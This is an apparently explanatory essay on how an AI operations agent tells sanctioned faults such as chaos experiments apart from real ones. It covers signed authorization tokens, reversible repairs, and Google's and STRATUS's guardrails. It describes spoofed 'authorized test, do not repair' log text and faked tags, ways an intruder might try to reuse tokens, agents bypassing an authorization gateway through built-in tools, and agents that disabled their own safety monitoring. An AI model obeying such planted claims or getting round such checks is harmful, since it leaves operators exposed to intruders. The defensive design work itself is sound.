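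The predictions also have to cover knock-on effects, which can be much larger than the injected fault. In a demonstration by Bukchin, a 250-millisecond delay in a pricing service added up to eleven seconds for one request, because the delay recurred for each item in the order. Seyedghorban and colleagues found that delays grew even more in ChatDev, a team of AI agents that write software together. Delaying one call to a language model by a second made the whole run 48 seconds longer on average, and delaying one message between agents made it 59 seconds longer. The medians were only about 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average. These figures are also rough because such systems vary from run to run even without a fault.

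If the shop's checkout takes eleven seconds on Tuesday and nobody predicted it, the agent shouldn't decide afterwards that the experiment probably explains the delay. Customers are waiting whatever the cause, and if the experiment did cause it, the engineers have found a weakness and will want to know at once.

### What standing down involves

The agent keeps watching the fault while leaving it alone. It writes down which experiment record it matched to the fault, when, and on what evidence, so that a person can check the decision and the agent doesn't later mistake the fault for a real failure. It also tells the experiment's owner that it has seen the fault and isn't acting on it, so that an owner who has cancelled the experiment can reply that the failure is real.

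The agent returns to normal duty as soon as the experiment ends or reaches its stop condition. In AWS Fault Injection Service, a team can link a stop condition to an alarm. If the alarm goes off, the service stops the experiment, and nobody can resume it. A team can also set the stop condition to "none". The record then gives the agent no limit to check, so the organization might reasonably forbid it to stand down for that experiment.

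Automatic stops can be slow. The newest data that Netflix's chaos platform could reliably get from its main telemetry system was typically five minutes old, so the engineers added a separate stream that reports every second. They also had to raise the stopping threshold substantially because error counts were so noisy. An agent that watches the same measurements can act as a backup. If failed payments pass 1% and the injected delay continues, the agent should end the experiment, or call the owner if it lacks permission, and then check whether the payments recover.

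An agent should treat missing data as a reason not to stand down. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) found that some faults they injected at Netflix also broke the mechanism for reporting errors, so no reports came in from customers' devices. They treated the missing reports as a failure and investigated, even though the cause might have been harmless. The shop's agent could do the same. If it can no longer measure failed payments, it can't tell whether the experiment has reached its stop condition, so it shouldn't assume that all is well.

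### Standing records for canary releases and decoys

A canary release needs a record that lasts for days. The record would list the new version, its servers, its share of traffic and the person who can withdraw it. Since nobody knows when the release will end, the record could expire after two days unless the release team renews it. If the new servers run short of memory, the agent tells the team but doesn't add memory itself.

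The agent can also use a comparison group. Netflix's chaos platform uses a statistical tool originally built for canary releases to compare its faulty group with its control group. Suppose the shop ran the old version on an equally small set of servers. If both sets ran short of memory, the new version would probably not be the cause, and the agent could treat the shortage as an ordinary fault.

When the record lists a decoy, the agent should tolerate only the deliberate weakness. It should leave the shop's storage account open but raise the alarm if someone downloads the file inside.

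An intruder with a list of decoys could avoid them. If the operations agent can read the list, anyone who takes over the agent, or talks it into answering questions, may be able to read it too. It's probably better to leave the list with the three people on the security team who already know about the decoy. They can lock the account's settings so that any change the agent attempts goes to the security team for approval. Some real accounts should have the same lock, or the lock would identify the decoys.

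### Records that are out of date or too broad

The records can mislead the agent. If the engineers cancel Tuesday's experiment but forget to delete its entry, the agent could ignore a real slowdown. Faults can also outlast their schedule. Chaos Mesh removes a fault automatically at the end of its duration, but setting a duration is optional. Bukchin notes that the usual kind of chaos rule stays in the cluster until someone removes it.

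Human responders have the same problem with maintenance windows, but a person who sees every payment fail will probably ignore the window and investigate, while an agent firmly instructed to stand down might not. It isn't clear how often this happens, because published accounts of outages hidden by a forgotten window are hard to find.

The shop can reduce the risk by having the agent reject any record without an end time, an owner or a specific target, and by limiting a chaos experiment to, say, an hour. It should also require numbers in the predictions, because almost any payment failure will match a prediction that "payments may be degraded". The agent can catch careless records with these rules, but to catch forged ones it needs authorization that it can verify.

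Some engineers will also forget to file a record. The agent will then treat the injected fault as a real one and may spoil the experiment, which gives those engineers a reason to file a record next time.

### Real faults during an experiment

A large real fault during an experiment is easy to notice. If the payment provider fails at 14:10, nearly every call will be slow or fail, instead of the 5% that the engineers predicted. A small fault that resembles the planned one is harder to notice. Suppose a real problem at the provider adds 300 milliseconds to another 1% of calls. The agent would count about 720 slow calls a minute instead of the expected 600. That is outside the usual range, and marks on the requests would show which slow calls the experiment didn't cause. Without marks, the agent would probably miss a fault that slowed only an extra 0.1% of calls. Missing it matters little during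 a twenty-minute experiment, but during a canary release the fault could go unnoticed for days.

When the agent can't tell whether the experiment explains a problem, the engineers can end the injection and see whether any of the problem remains. They lose little by doing so, because a real fault would have made their results hard to interpret anyway. Netflix also doesn't allow chaos experiments while it is moving traffic away from a troubled region, partly because the move breaks the platform's assumptions about how many requests each region is receiving. The shop's agent should likewise make sure the western experiment has ended before it sends any eastern customers there.

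### Damage that outlasts the experiment

A problem can continue after engineers stop injecting the fault that caused it. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behavior keeps it there. Earlier researchers defined this as a lasting overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers cases like that of the gaming platform's servers.

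The best-known example is a retry storm. Farahbakhsh and colleagues model a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The sender retries each unanswered request every four steps. The server recovers from a brief surge in demand, but a longer surge leaves so many requests waiting that the retries alone keep it overloaded, and the backlog continues to grow after demand returns to 30. Roughly, 20 waiting requests produce five retries per step, which uses up all the spare capacity.

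Tuesday's experiment could cause a metastable failure at the shop. Delayed payment calls time out, the checkout sends them again, and the extra calls slow the payment service further. At 14:20 the engineers remove the delay, but payments stay slow. The slowdown won't clear up by itself, though an agent might expect it to because the experiment that caused it is over.

Such failures can be severe. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 of them at 11 organizations, mostly from public incident reports. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable failures. None of the listed triggers was a chaos experiment, but they included routine work such as maintenance and a rolling restart (restarting servers a few at a time). Public reports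 tend to cover the worst incidents, so a typical metastable failure may be milder.

This is why Tuesday's record includes an expected recovery time. If payments aren't back to normal by 14:22, the agent should treat the slowdown as a real outage, even if the experiment started it. It also has to look beyond what started the slowdown. The researchers who introduced the idea of metastable failures, quoted in Brooker (2021), place the root cause in the feedback loop rather than the trigger. In more than half of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied, engineers directly reduced the load on the system, for example by dropping requests. The shop's agent could limit retries or turn some requests away until the payment service catches up.

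It may not have to wait until 14:22, because retries would increase calls to the payment service while the experiment was still running, and the engineers hadn't predicted that.

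## The case for accepting only authorization the agent can verify

The shop's agent leaves Tuesday's delay alone because it finds a matching entry in the shared record. But anyone who can write to that record can get the same result. If an entry, or just the words "this is a drill", can switch off a defense, every attacker has a reason to try it. The attempt takes almost no effort, and an attacker is hardly worse off if the agent doesn't believe the claim.

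An operator can remove most of this incentive by having the agent accept only authorization it can verify. The agent checks for signed permission from someone entitled to give it, and treats any fault without that permission as real. If engineers inject a fault without getting permission, the agent may fix it and end their experiment.

### Messages an intruder could have written

How far the agent can rely on a message depends on who could have written it. Log text is especially weak evidence. A web server typically records parts of each request, such as the browser name, which the visitor's own software supplies. A stranger can therefore put "authorized test, do not repair" in the shop's logs without breaking in.

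An intruder needs an account to post in the company chat, but could get one by tricking a clerk out of a password, which is how the shop's red-team testers start. Ticket comments have the same weakness, and outsiders can also write them where a help desk turns incoming email into tickets. Resource tags, the short labels that engineers attach to servers and storage accounts, look more official but can also be faked. An intruder who has taken over an account with permission to edit tags can put "chaos-test" on the server they are using to steal data.

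These messages are still useful, because they can tell the agent whom to ask. A company can also make its logs harder to alter. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an operator that claims its logs are complete and tamper-proof should check their signatures against a checkpoint that another party holds, and compare the logs with a second record that the agent doesn't write. These measures protect entries after they arrive, including any lies that a visitor sends to the log.

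*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway, a separate program that approves or refuses an AI agent's actions. The gateway gives no authority to the text of a message, even if it includes a claim that the owner approved something. It checks only whose secret key signed the message and what that person is allowed to do. This avoids relying on the language model's judgment, which helps because some models accept false claims much more readily than others. Models can also infer permission that nobody gave. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

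### What a verifiable authorization contains

Verifiable authorization usually takes the form of a token, a short piece of data that the issuer signs. Tuesday's might look like this:

| Field | Tuesday's token |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The payment team, which owns the shop's connection to the payment service |
| Recipient | The shop's operations agent |
| Target | Calls to the payment service, western region only |
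| Permitted fault | Up to 300 milliseconds of added delay on up to 5% of calls |
| Permitted response | Leave the delay alone and keep watching it |
| Start and expiry | Tuesday, 14:00 to 14:20 |
| Single-use identifier | A long random number that appears in no other token |
| Signature | A code computed from all the fields above with the payment team's private key |

Most of these fields also appear in the token that *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) specifies for AI agents that carry out authorized attacks.

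A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The payment team keeps the private key secret and gives the agent the public key in advance. The team's software computes the signature from the private key and the exact contents of the token, and the agent can use the public key to check that the signature matches those contents. If someone changes 5% to 50% in the token, the check fails, and nobody can make a new valid signature without the private key.

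Kodathala's gateway and the tool that dos Santos tested use a simpler method called HMAC, in which the same secret key both makes and checks signatures. Dos Santos recommends key pairs instead, to separate the client who grants permission from the operator who uses it. The shop has a similar reason to prefer key pairs, because an intruder who took over its agent could use an HMAC key to write new tokens but could use a public key only to check them.

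Unlike the shop's token, which permits its agent to leave something alone, these designs permit an AI agent to act. The checks are much the same, but nobody seems to have tested them on an operations agent deciding whether to intervene.

### What the agent checks on Tuesday

When the engineers present the token at 14:00, the agent's checking software confirms that:

1. The signature is valid, according to a public key the agent already had. (A key that arrives with the token proves nothing.)
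2. The issuer is entitled to authorize faults in this target.
3. The token is meant for this agent.
4. The current time is between the start and the expiry.
5. Nobody has used the identifier before.
6. The payment team hasn't revoked the token.
7. The fault in the telemetry matches the target, type and size in the token, in the same way as it would have to match an experiment record.
8. The agent's own standing rules allow it to ignore this kind of fault.

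If any of these checks fails, the agent treats the fault as real. The last check comes from dos Santos, who treats a token as an upper limit that local settings can lower but the agent's reasoning cannot raise. For example, the shop could require the agent to respond whenever someone copies the customer database, even if a valid token permits the copying.

The agent needs to repeat some of the checks during the experiment. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for people and AI agents, requires a fresh check of a permission's status each time someone relies on it. The protocol is about transactions, but the same rule would let the payment team cancel Tuesday's experiment at 14:07. If the agent checks for revocation every thirty seconds, it returns to normal duty by 14:08.

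Suppose an intruder finds a copy of the token on an engineer's laptop. The intruder could try several things:

| Attempt | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Present the copy again at 14:10 to cover a second delay in the payment service | The engineers have already used the identifier |
| Present it on Wednesday | It expired on Tuesday at 14:20 |
| Use it to cover an attack on the customer database | The token's target is the payment service |
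| Change the target to the customer database | The signature no longer matches the contents |
| Write a new token and sign it with the intruder's own key | The agent doesn't have that key on its list |

The intruder could succeed by presenting the copied token at 14:00, a few seconds before the engineers present theirs. But this would only make the agent ignore a 300-millisecond delay for twenty minutes, as it was going to do anyway. The engineers' attempt would then fail, so they would know that somebody had copied the token.

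If the shop runs several copies of its agent, they need a shared list of used identifiers. Otherwise the intruder could use the same token once with each copy. Kodathala's gateway keeps such a list, and by default it rejects any message whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. The gateway's checks added at most 0.03 milliseconds to each decision, so they shouldn't slow the agent noticeably.

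The software can still get the comparison wrong. Dos Santos tested these checks on NeuroSploit, the author's own tool for AI-run penetration tests. The tool refused an altered token and one signed with the wrong key, flagged an expired one, and dropped an unauthorized machine from a list of permitted targets. But when the main target of the test was outside the permission, the tool scanned it anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed. This was one version of one tool, and the fault may be easy to fix, but it shows that a company should test the wrong-target case separately, because sound cryptography won't catch it.

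### An alarm that only a valid token can silence

The checks help only if the agent can't bypass them. Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools alongside the gateway. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without ever calling the gateway. Kodathala's remedy is to disable the overlapping tools.

That remedy isn't enough when an agent wrongly stands down. A gateway can refuse a command, but an agent that mistakes a real fault for a drill may do nothing, so the gateway has no command to refuse.

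The shop can deal with this by raising the alarm by default. When payments slow down, ordinary software opens an alert and pages a person after five minutes unless the fault has gone or the checking software has accepted a token for it. An agent that wrongly decides the fault is a drill then delays the response by five minutes but can't prevent it. If there is an intruder in the customer database, five minutes may be too long to wait, so the shop could page someone at once.

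### Phone calls and second signatures

Sometimes the agent will find a plausible claim that a fault is deliberate but no valid token, for example because an engineer started the experiment before signing anything. The agent can then check the claim through a separate channel, by looking up the system's owner in the staff directory and contacting them, while it continues to treat the fault as real.

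If someone claims by chat that a fault is deliberate, a reply in the same chat is poor evidence, because an intruder may control the account. The agent should also ask the owner a specific question, such as "Did you authorize a 300-millisecond delay on western payment calls until 14:20?", because someone thinking of a different drill could say yes to "Are you running a drill?" If nobody answers, the agent has no authorization. If the owner confirms, they can issue a token so that the agent doesn't have to judge a voice on the phone.

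For riskier exercises, the shop can require two signatures, for example one from the system's owner and one from the security team, each made on a separate device. A thief would then need both keys, and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. This seems excessive for an exercise that briefly delays payments, but it makes more sense for one in which the agent would have to ignore someone moving through the network.

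A second signature adds little if the second person approves everything, or if both people make the same mistake about what they are entitled to approve.

### The Iowa courthouse

In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. The courts didn't want local police to know beforehand, so they gave the testers a signed letter to show to anyone who caught them. Shortly after midnight on September 11, two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, set off the alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse and waited for the police.

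*Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the testers' later lawsuit, gives their side of the story and relies heavily on police video. At 12:41 a.m. the testers handed over their driver's licenses and the letter. A sergeant phoned one of the court employees who had signed it, and the employee confirmed that the test was authorized. At 12:54 a deputy told the testers they could leave. The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived two minutes later and objected that the building belonged to the county rather than the courts. Deputies arrested the testers at 1:04. Their bonds rose to $50,000 each, and they spent about 20 hours in jail.

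Other accounts make the confirmation less clear. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) quotes an Ars Technica report that one contact on the letter didn't answer the phone and another doubted the men had permission for physical break-ins. The sheriff also believed they had broken a rule against forcing doors open, but according to the testers' filing, the rules expressly allowed lockpicking.

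The letter listed the phone numbers of people who could confirm it, and the sergeant may well have used one of those. That would be a weak check, since a burglar could print an accomplice's number on a forged letter. The sheriff later made a better one. In his testimony, he said that he came to believe the story that morning, after a court administrator he already knew confirmed that the people named in the letter were state employees. (The testers' lawyers argue that he had enough information well before that.)

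But verifying the letter wouldn't have settled whether the state courts could authorize a break-in at a county courthouse. The letter was genuine and the courts had hired the testers, but the sheriff denied that the courts had this authority. The Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside law firm investigating for the courts thought they could probably manage security in the areas they oversaw, but found it unclear whether this extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The firm also found the contract ambiguous and said the biggest failure was not considering the effect on the counties, which provide security for their courthouses.

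Extra signatures hadn't helped, because all three signers worked for the state courts. Iowa's chief justice responded by banning testers from physically breaking in or entering after hours. He also ordered court administrators to consult local officials about tests and have a lawyer review every contract.

Prosecutors reduced the burglary charges to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff, who agreed on January 21, 2026, to pay them $600,000, according to their lawyer's statement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). The settlement did not resolve who could have authorized the test. The sheriff had insisted that only he could, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

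This case involved people and a building, but an operations agent could face the same dispute over a shared database. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Fernández-Fernández (2026) states more generally that proof of identity or delegation may be necessary but does not show that a particular request is authorized.

### Only the owner can sanction a fault

A sanctioned fault needs permission from the owner of the system it affects. The agent therefore needs a list of which keys can authorize faults in which systems. The shop has to maintain that list itself and keep it where token issuers can't edit it, or an issuer could claim to own any system. *Provable Authority* proposes looking up an AI agent's authority in the same organizational record that governs human delegates. The shop would then avoid keeping two lists that could disagree.

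On Tuesday, the payment team can authorize the delay because the engineers add it to the shop's own calls. If they wanted to slow down the payment provider's servers instead, the provider would have to sign the authorization, because a contract to use a service doesn't include permission to break it.

Many systems affect more than one team. Suppose engineers slow down a database that both the checkout and warehouse software depend on. The database team can authorize the delay in its own system, but if the engineers predict that the warehouse software will also slow down, the warehouse team should sign the authorization too. A slowdown that the engineers didn't predict still counts as a real fault.

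Ownership can be hard to establish. Coalfire's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that the company hadn't understood that the state owned some things and the county owned others. Large companies also have old servers that no team claims. The agent should treat any fault in these servers as unsanctioned, which may encourage a team to take ownership of them.

An owner can also delegate. The payment team might give a token to an AI agent that runs chaos experiments, and that agent might pass part of the job to a helper. *AgentCap* (2026) gives rules for such chains. The helper's token must cover the same action and the same resource, and it can't allow more uses or last longer than the original. It must also allow fewer further delegations, which guarantees that the chain ends. Under these rules, the helper can't turn permission to delay payment calls into permission to shut down the payment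 service.

### When an attacker has a genuine token

A thief who steals the payment team's private key can sign tokens that pass every signature check. A signature proves that a key granted authority, but not that a person intended the particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this limitation the intent gap, and more cryptography doesn't close it.

The shop can make a stolen key less useful. If each system has its own key, the payment key can't authorize anything in the customer database. The team can keep its key in a device that signs tokens but never releases the key, although an intruder who controls the team's computer may still be able to sign tokens with it. Every new token could also trigger a message to the owner's phone, so that an owner who is awake can revoke a token they didn't sign within a minute or so.

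An insider is harder to stop, because an engineer entitled to sign tokens can sign one that covers a theft, and a message to that engineer's own phone won't help. Requiring a second signature from another team would make this harder, as would a rule that the agent never ignores certain events. Investigators would also need a copy of the signing log that the engineer can't alter.

An intruder might instead take over the tool that injects the faults. JFrog's *Chaotic Deputy* (2025) describes several serious flaws that the company's researchers found in Chaos Mesh. In the tool's default configuration, an intruder with a foothold anywhere in a Kubernetes cluster could use the tool's own functions to cause faults and then take over the whole cluster. Chaos Mesh's developers released a fix in August 2025, before the flaws became public. CISA's note in the official record for one flaw, JFrog's *OS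 command injection in Chaos Mesh via the cleanTcs mutation* (2025), listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

JFrog's demonstrations didn't involve fake experiment records. But suppose the shop's chaos tool writes an experiment record whenever it injects a fault, and also holds the key that signs tokens. An intruder who took over the tool could then produce a real fault with a genuine record and a valid token, and the agent would find that all three matched.

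The shop should therefore keep the signing key out of the tool. The payment team signs the token on a separate system, and the tool only presents it. An intruder who controls the tool can still cause faults, but the agent will treat them as real unless they match a token already in force. On Tuesday afternoon, this would limit the intruder to slowing payments slightly.

The agent should treat the chaos tool's live status with the same caution. It can use the status to check whether an authorized experiment has started, but not to verify that anyone authorized it.

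### Exercises that have to stay secret

The shop shouldn't give the agent a token before a red-team exercise, because the agent would then know about the exercise. The testers can carry the token instead and present it only after the agent catches them, much as the testers in Iowa carried their letter. The shop still learns whether the agent noticed the intrusion and how quickly.

In a test under the EU's financial rules, even this may reveal too much, because the defenders aren't supposed to know about the test. The control team can handle the agent's escalation instead, since an agent that follows the normal procedure will reach a member of that team without knowing the team exists. The token remains a last resort, for example if the agent is about to shut down a critical server and nobody on the control team is answering.

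### When the agent can't check

An outage may also take down the systems the agent uses to verify tokens. Suppose the shop's internal network fails at 14:08 on Tuesday. The agent can still check a token's signature and expiry because, as *AgentCap* points out, a verifier can authenticate a signed token without contacting the issuer. But the agent can't find out whether the payment team revoked the token at 14:07, or whether another copy of the agent has already accepted a new one.

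When the agent cannot reach the revocation service, refusing the token is the better default. If the agent accepted it, an attacker who knocked out the service could keep using a token that the owner had cancelled. If the agent refuses, the attacker can only spoil the experiment. Because brief network failures are common, the shop might allow one minute of lost contact for a token that passed every check at 14:00, but it should allow none for a new token.

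Once that minute is over, the agent treats the payment delay as real. It tells the chaos tool to end the injection, or asks the engineers to do so if it lacks permission. It alerts the people on call and phones the experiment's owner, using a copy of the staff directory it keeps for network outages. It also continues to investigate and makes the repairs it is normally allowed to make. If payments return to normal when the injection ends, the shop has lost eleven minutes of an experiment; otherwise, the agent is already working on a real outage.

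## The case for limiting what the agent can do when it is unsure

The shop's agent will sometimes misjudge a fault, however good its information. Engineers forget to file records, tokens fail to verify, and the one person who could say whether a fault is deliberate may be asleep. An operator can plan for this by limiting the agent, while it is unsure, to actions that do little harm if it is wrong.

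An agent that requires verified authorization makes its normal repairs whenever it can't check a token. A more limited agent would start with the steps that are easiest to undo and leave most of the others to a person.

### Ranking actions by the cost of a mistake

The cost of a mistaken action depends mainly on whether anyone can reverse it and on how many systems and people it reaches. For a fault of unknown status, the shop might set these limits:

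| Action | Cost if the agent is wrong | May the agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Observe telemetry | Almost none | Yes |
| Annotate the incident ticket | Somebody reads a misleading note | Yes |
| Ask the system's owner | A minute of the owner's time | Yes |
| Press the experiment's stop control | The engineers have to start again | Yes, once the fault is hurting customers |
| Reroute traffic | The backup may overload, and any experiment is lost | Only within preset limits, if customers are suffering and stopping an experiment is impossible or hasn't helped |
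| Restart a service | Unfinished work and evidence in memory disappear | Only one copy out of many |
| Revoke credentials | People or programs lose access | It may suspend an account it suspects; a person decides on permanent revocation |
| Delete data or machines | The loss may be permanent | No |
| Notify outsiders | Nobody can take the message back | No |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a similar scale with five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". It counts an action as fully restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An email to the payment provider fails the last test even if the agent can delete its own copy. The paper suggests requiring approval for every change to access or availability, which would probably include rerouting. The table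 is less strict about rerouting because waiting for approval while payments fail could cost the shop more than a needless reroute.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, score repairs from 0 to 1 by how easily someone can undo them. Restoring an earlier configuration scores 0.90 and moving traffic 0.30. Restarting a service scores 0.10, which is surprisingly low for such a common remedy.

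Their system, GuardedAct, combines this score with reach. It tries each proposed repair on a simulated copy of the system and estimates the damage to dependent services, giving busier services more weight. It then calculates:

confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the repair's predicted damage, Bmax is the largest predicted damage among the repairs under consideration, and r is the reversibility score. GuardedAct carries out a repair without human approval if its confidence score is at least 0.6. If a restart is the most damaging option, it scores 0.10 and GuardedAct refers it to a person. If a restart has a quarter of the worst option's predicted damage, it scores about 0.78 and GuardedAct carries it out. One weakness is that the formula compares repairs only with each other, so a fairly dangerous repair can still pass when every option is dangerous.

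In 500 trials on a demonstration social network, a language model acting without these checks damaged 25.6% of the services that had been healthy, compared with 5.2% for GuardedAct. GuardedAct also restored the system more often, in 87.4% of trials compared with 64%, though it sent 35% of its actions to people. The trials covered only one small test system and five kinds of fault, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real company.

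Few products can reverse what their agents have done. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) surveyed the public documentation of 50 agent systems, 38 of them working products and frameworks rather than research prototypes. Among the working systems, 37 offered human approval and 37 offered sandboxing (running the agent in a confined environment), but none offered a general way to compensate for an action that had already taken effect in the outside world. A company that wants its agent to make only reversible repairs will probably have to build much of the undo mechanism on its own.

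### Stopping the experiment instead of repairing around it

Suppose on Tuesday the agent sees a delay running in the chaos tool but has no valid token for it. At 14:03 it notes the slow calls on the incident ticket and messages the engineer named in the tool. Nobody answers, but payments are still going through, so the agent keeps watching. At 14:09, 2% of payments fail, so the agent presses stop in the chaos tool.

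Stopping the experiment is usually better than restarting the payment service or switching to the backup provider. A restarted service would still be slow, because the chaos tool would keep delaying its calls. Switching providers would work, but someone would have to switch back later, and the recovery could mislead the engineers. If the agent stops the experiment, the tool's history shows that it ended early.

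A mistaken stop also does little harm. AWS's *Stop an experiment* explains that its Fault Injection Service finishes any outstanding "post actions", the steps that follow an injected fault, before the experiment stops. AWS says engineers can then start a new experiment from the same template. The shop loses perhaps half an hour of an engineer's time.

The agent needs permission to stop experiments but not to start, edit or delete them. Before stopping one, it should try to contact the owner and wait for signs of harm. Otherwise, it would stop every experiment at the first slow request.

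Many faults, such as real outages and intrusions, have no stop control. As far as the agent knows, neither does a secret red-team exercise. In these cases the agent has to choose among the remaining actions, and it matters a great deal whether it can undo them.

### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed an operations system around the ability to undo its own mistakes. It consists of four agents. A detection agent looks for failures, and a diagnosis agent locates them and finds their cause. Both have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and makes repairs, and an undo agent reverses them if they don't help. Ordinary program code, rather than a language model, decides which agent runs next.

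The mitigation agent follows a rule called transactional no-regression. The rule needs a measure of how badly the system is doing, which Chen and colleagues define as:

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here s is the state of the system, A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that reflect how much each problem matters. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each repair then goes as follows:

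1. The mitigation agent records the current state, s_pre.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands, which leaves the system in a new state, s_post.
3. It keeps the changes if the system hasn't crashed and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre). Otherwise the undo agent restores s_pre.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undoing a plan restores the earlier state exactly, and every plan has a limited number of commands. If they hold, a successful plan leaves severity the same or lower, and undoing a failed plan returns severity to its earlier value. So between plans, severity never rises above its level when STRATUS first detected the failure.

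Severity can rise during a plan. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the agent keeps the change. In another, a bad software image raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. The other agents don't see the values in between, which Chen and colleagues call "hidden", but customers would notice a severity of 30.

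Before STRATUS's mitigation agent changes a setting or removes a pod, it adds the action and the affected resource's earlier state to a stack. To undo a plan, the undo agent works through the stack from newest to oldest and tells Kubernetes to restore each resource. STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

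With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 6 for the next best agent. It solved half of the 18 problems in ITBench, compared with about 9% for the benchmark's own agent. GPT-4o is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Chen and colleagues also tested STRATUS with parts of its design removed, and those results are more useful. On AIOpsLab, it solved only two problems when limited to a single attempt. It solved only three when it could try again without first undoing the failed repair, apparently because failed repairs left the system harder to fix.

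On ITBench, undoing actions made no difference. In eight of the problems, STRATUS found that restarting the failing pods made the fault disappear, because the fault injector didn't recognize the replacements. Chen and colleagues point out that this might not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting. It would work on some chaos experiments, where the agent would end the experiment by accident and its own measurements would show a successful repair.

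STRATUS also reported faults that weren't there. With GPT-4o, it detected all 29 faults in AIOpsLab's detection problems but got all three fault-free cases wrong, the same score as an agent that always answered "fault".

### When a repair improves health and ruins an experiment

The no-regression rule doesn't protect Tuesday's experiment. Suppose the injected delay triggers one alert with a weight of 5. The agent reroutes payments, the alert clears, and severity falls from 5 to 0. Under the rule, the agent keeps the change, because nothing in the formula represents what the engineers wanted to learn.

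The shop could add a term for disrupted experiments, with a weight of 10. Severity would then rise from 5 to 10, and the undo agent would switch payments back. But the experiment would still have lost the minutes when the checkout ran without the delay. To protect an experiment, an agent has to check for one before it acts.

Experiments also make it harder to measure whether a repair worked. If the agent starts a repair at 14:18 and the engineers remove the delay at 14:20, severity falls and the agent credits its repair. If they start an experiment while the agent is fixing something else, severity rises and the agent may undo a good repair. STRATUS allows only one of its own agents to make changes at a time, but that doesn't stop an engineer or a chaos tool from making changes too.

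Undoing a repair can destroy other people's work too. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit as a colleague might, and then restored the saved original. This erased the later edit in all eight cases. A second procedure, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, kept the later edit every time but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. STRATUS reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it, by restoring individual resources rather than the whole system.

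The severity formula is a poor guide to attacks. An intruder who copies the customer database may trigger no alert, break no service commitment and leave every machine healthy. If the agent locks the intruder out and this stops a payment program from working, severity rises and the rule requires the agent to undo the lockout.

### Google's guardrails

Google enforces many of its agent's limits outside the agent itself. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes AI Operator, an agent that responds first to production alerts at Google and has handled thousands of incidents. It can't change production directly, so it sends each proposed repair to a separate control system, Actus, which does a dry run to predict the effects, confirms that the repair addresses an open incident, and checks for other actions in progress.

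How much AI Operator may do alone depends on its autonomy level. Google has five levels. At L0, people do everything. At L1, the agent can only investigate and make suggestions. At L2, it also carries out repairs that a person has approved, and at L3 it acts alone in well-defined situations. At L4, it manages a whole incident and changes its approach as it goes. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An agent moves up a level only after its repairs have matched often enough with those that human experts judged correct.

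Actus can also lower the level during an incident. If an agent asks to act alone at L3 but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus reduces the request to L2 and sends it to a person. In a larger emergency, engineers can press a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress, blocks new ones or withdraws L3 permission everywhere.

Google also gives each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, and grants permissions only when the agent needs them. Rate limits and automatic cut-offs stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE* that every agent needs an automated or manual backup, and that business continuity plans must allow for the AI failing.

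For the shop, the automatic drop to L2 is probably the most useful of these. Google's risk assessment includes factors such as current deployments, active incidents and the time of day, and the shop could add the possibility that a chaos experiment is running. Checking for an open incident wouldn't help, because an injected delay can open an incident just as a real one can. The paper gives no figures for how often Actus has stopped a harmful repair.

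### Should an agent be the first responder?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should be on call instead of people. Companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore small warning signs. An agent can investigate all of them. It should fix what it can and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea, but suggests starting small by giving an agent read access, having it report on the noisiest alert for two weeks, and counting how often the engineers reach a conclusion that it missed.

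Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* and expects agents to fix many incidents. The danger is that they will try to fix a complex incident, fail, and make it worse. People then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

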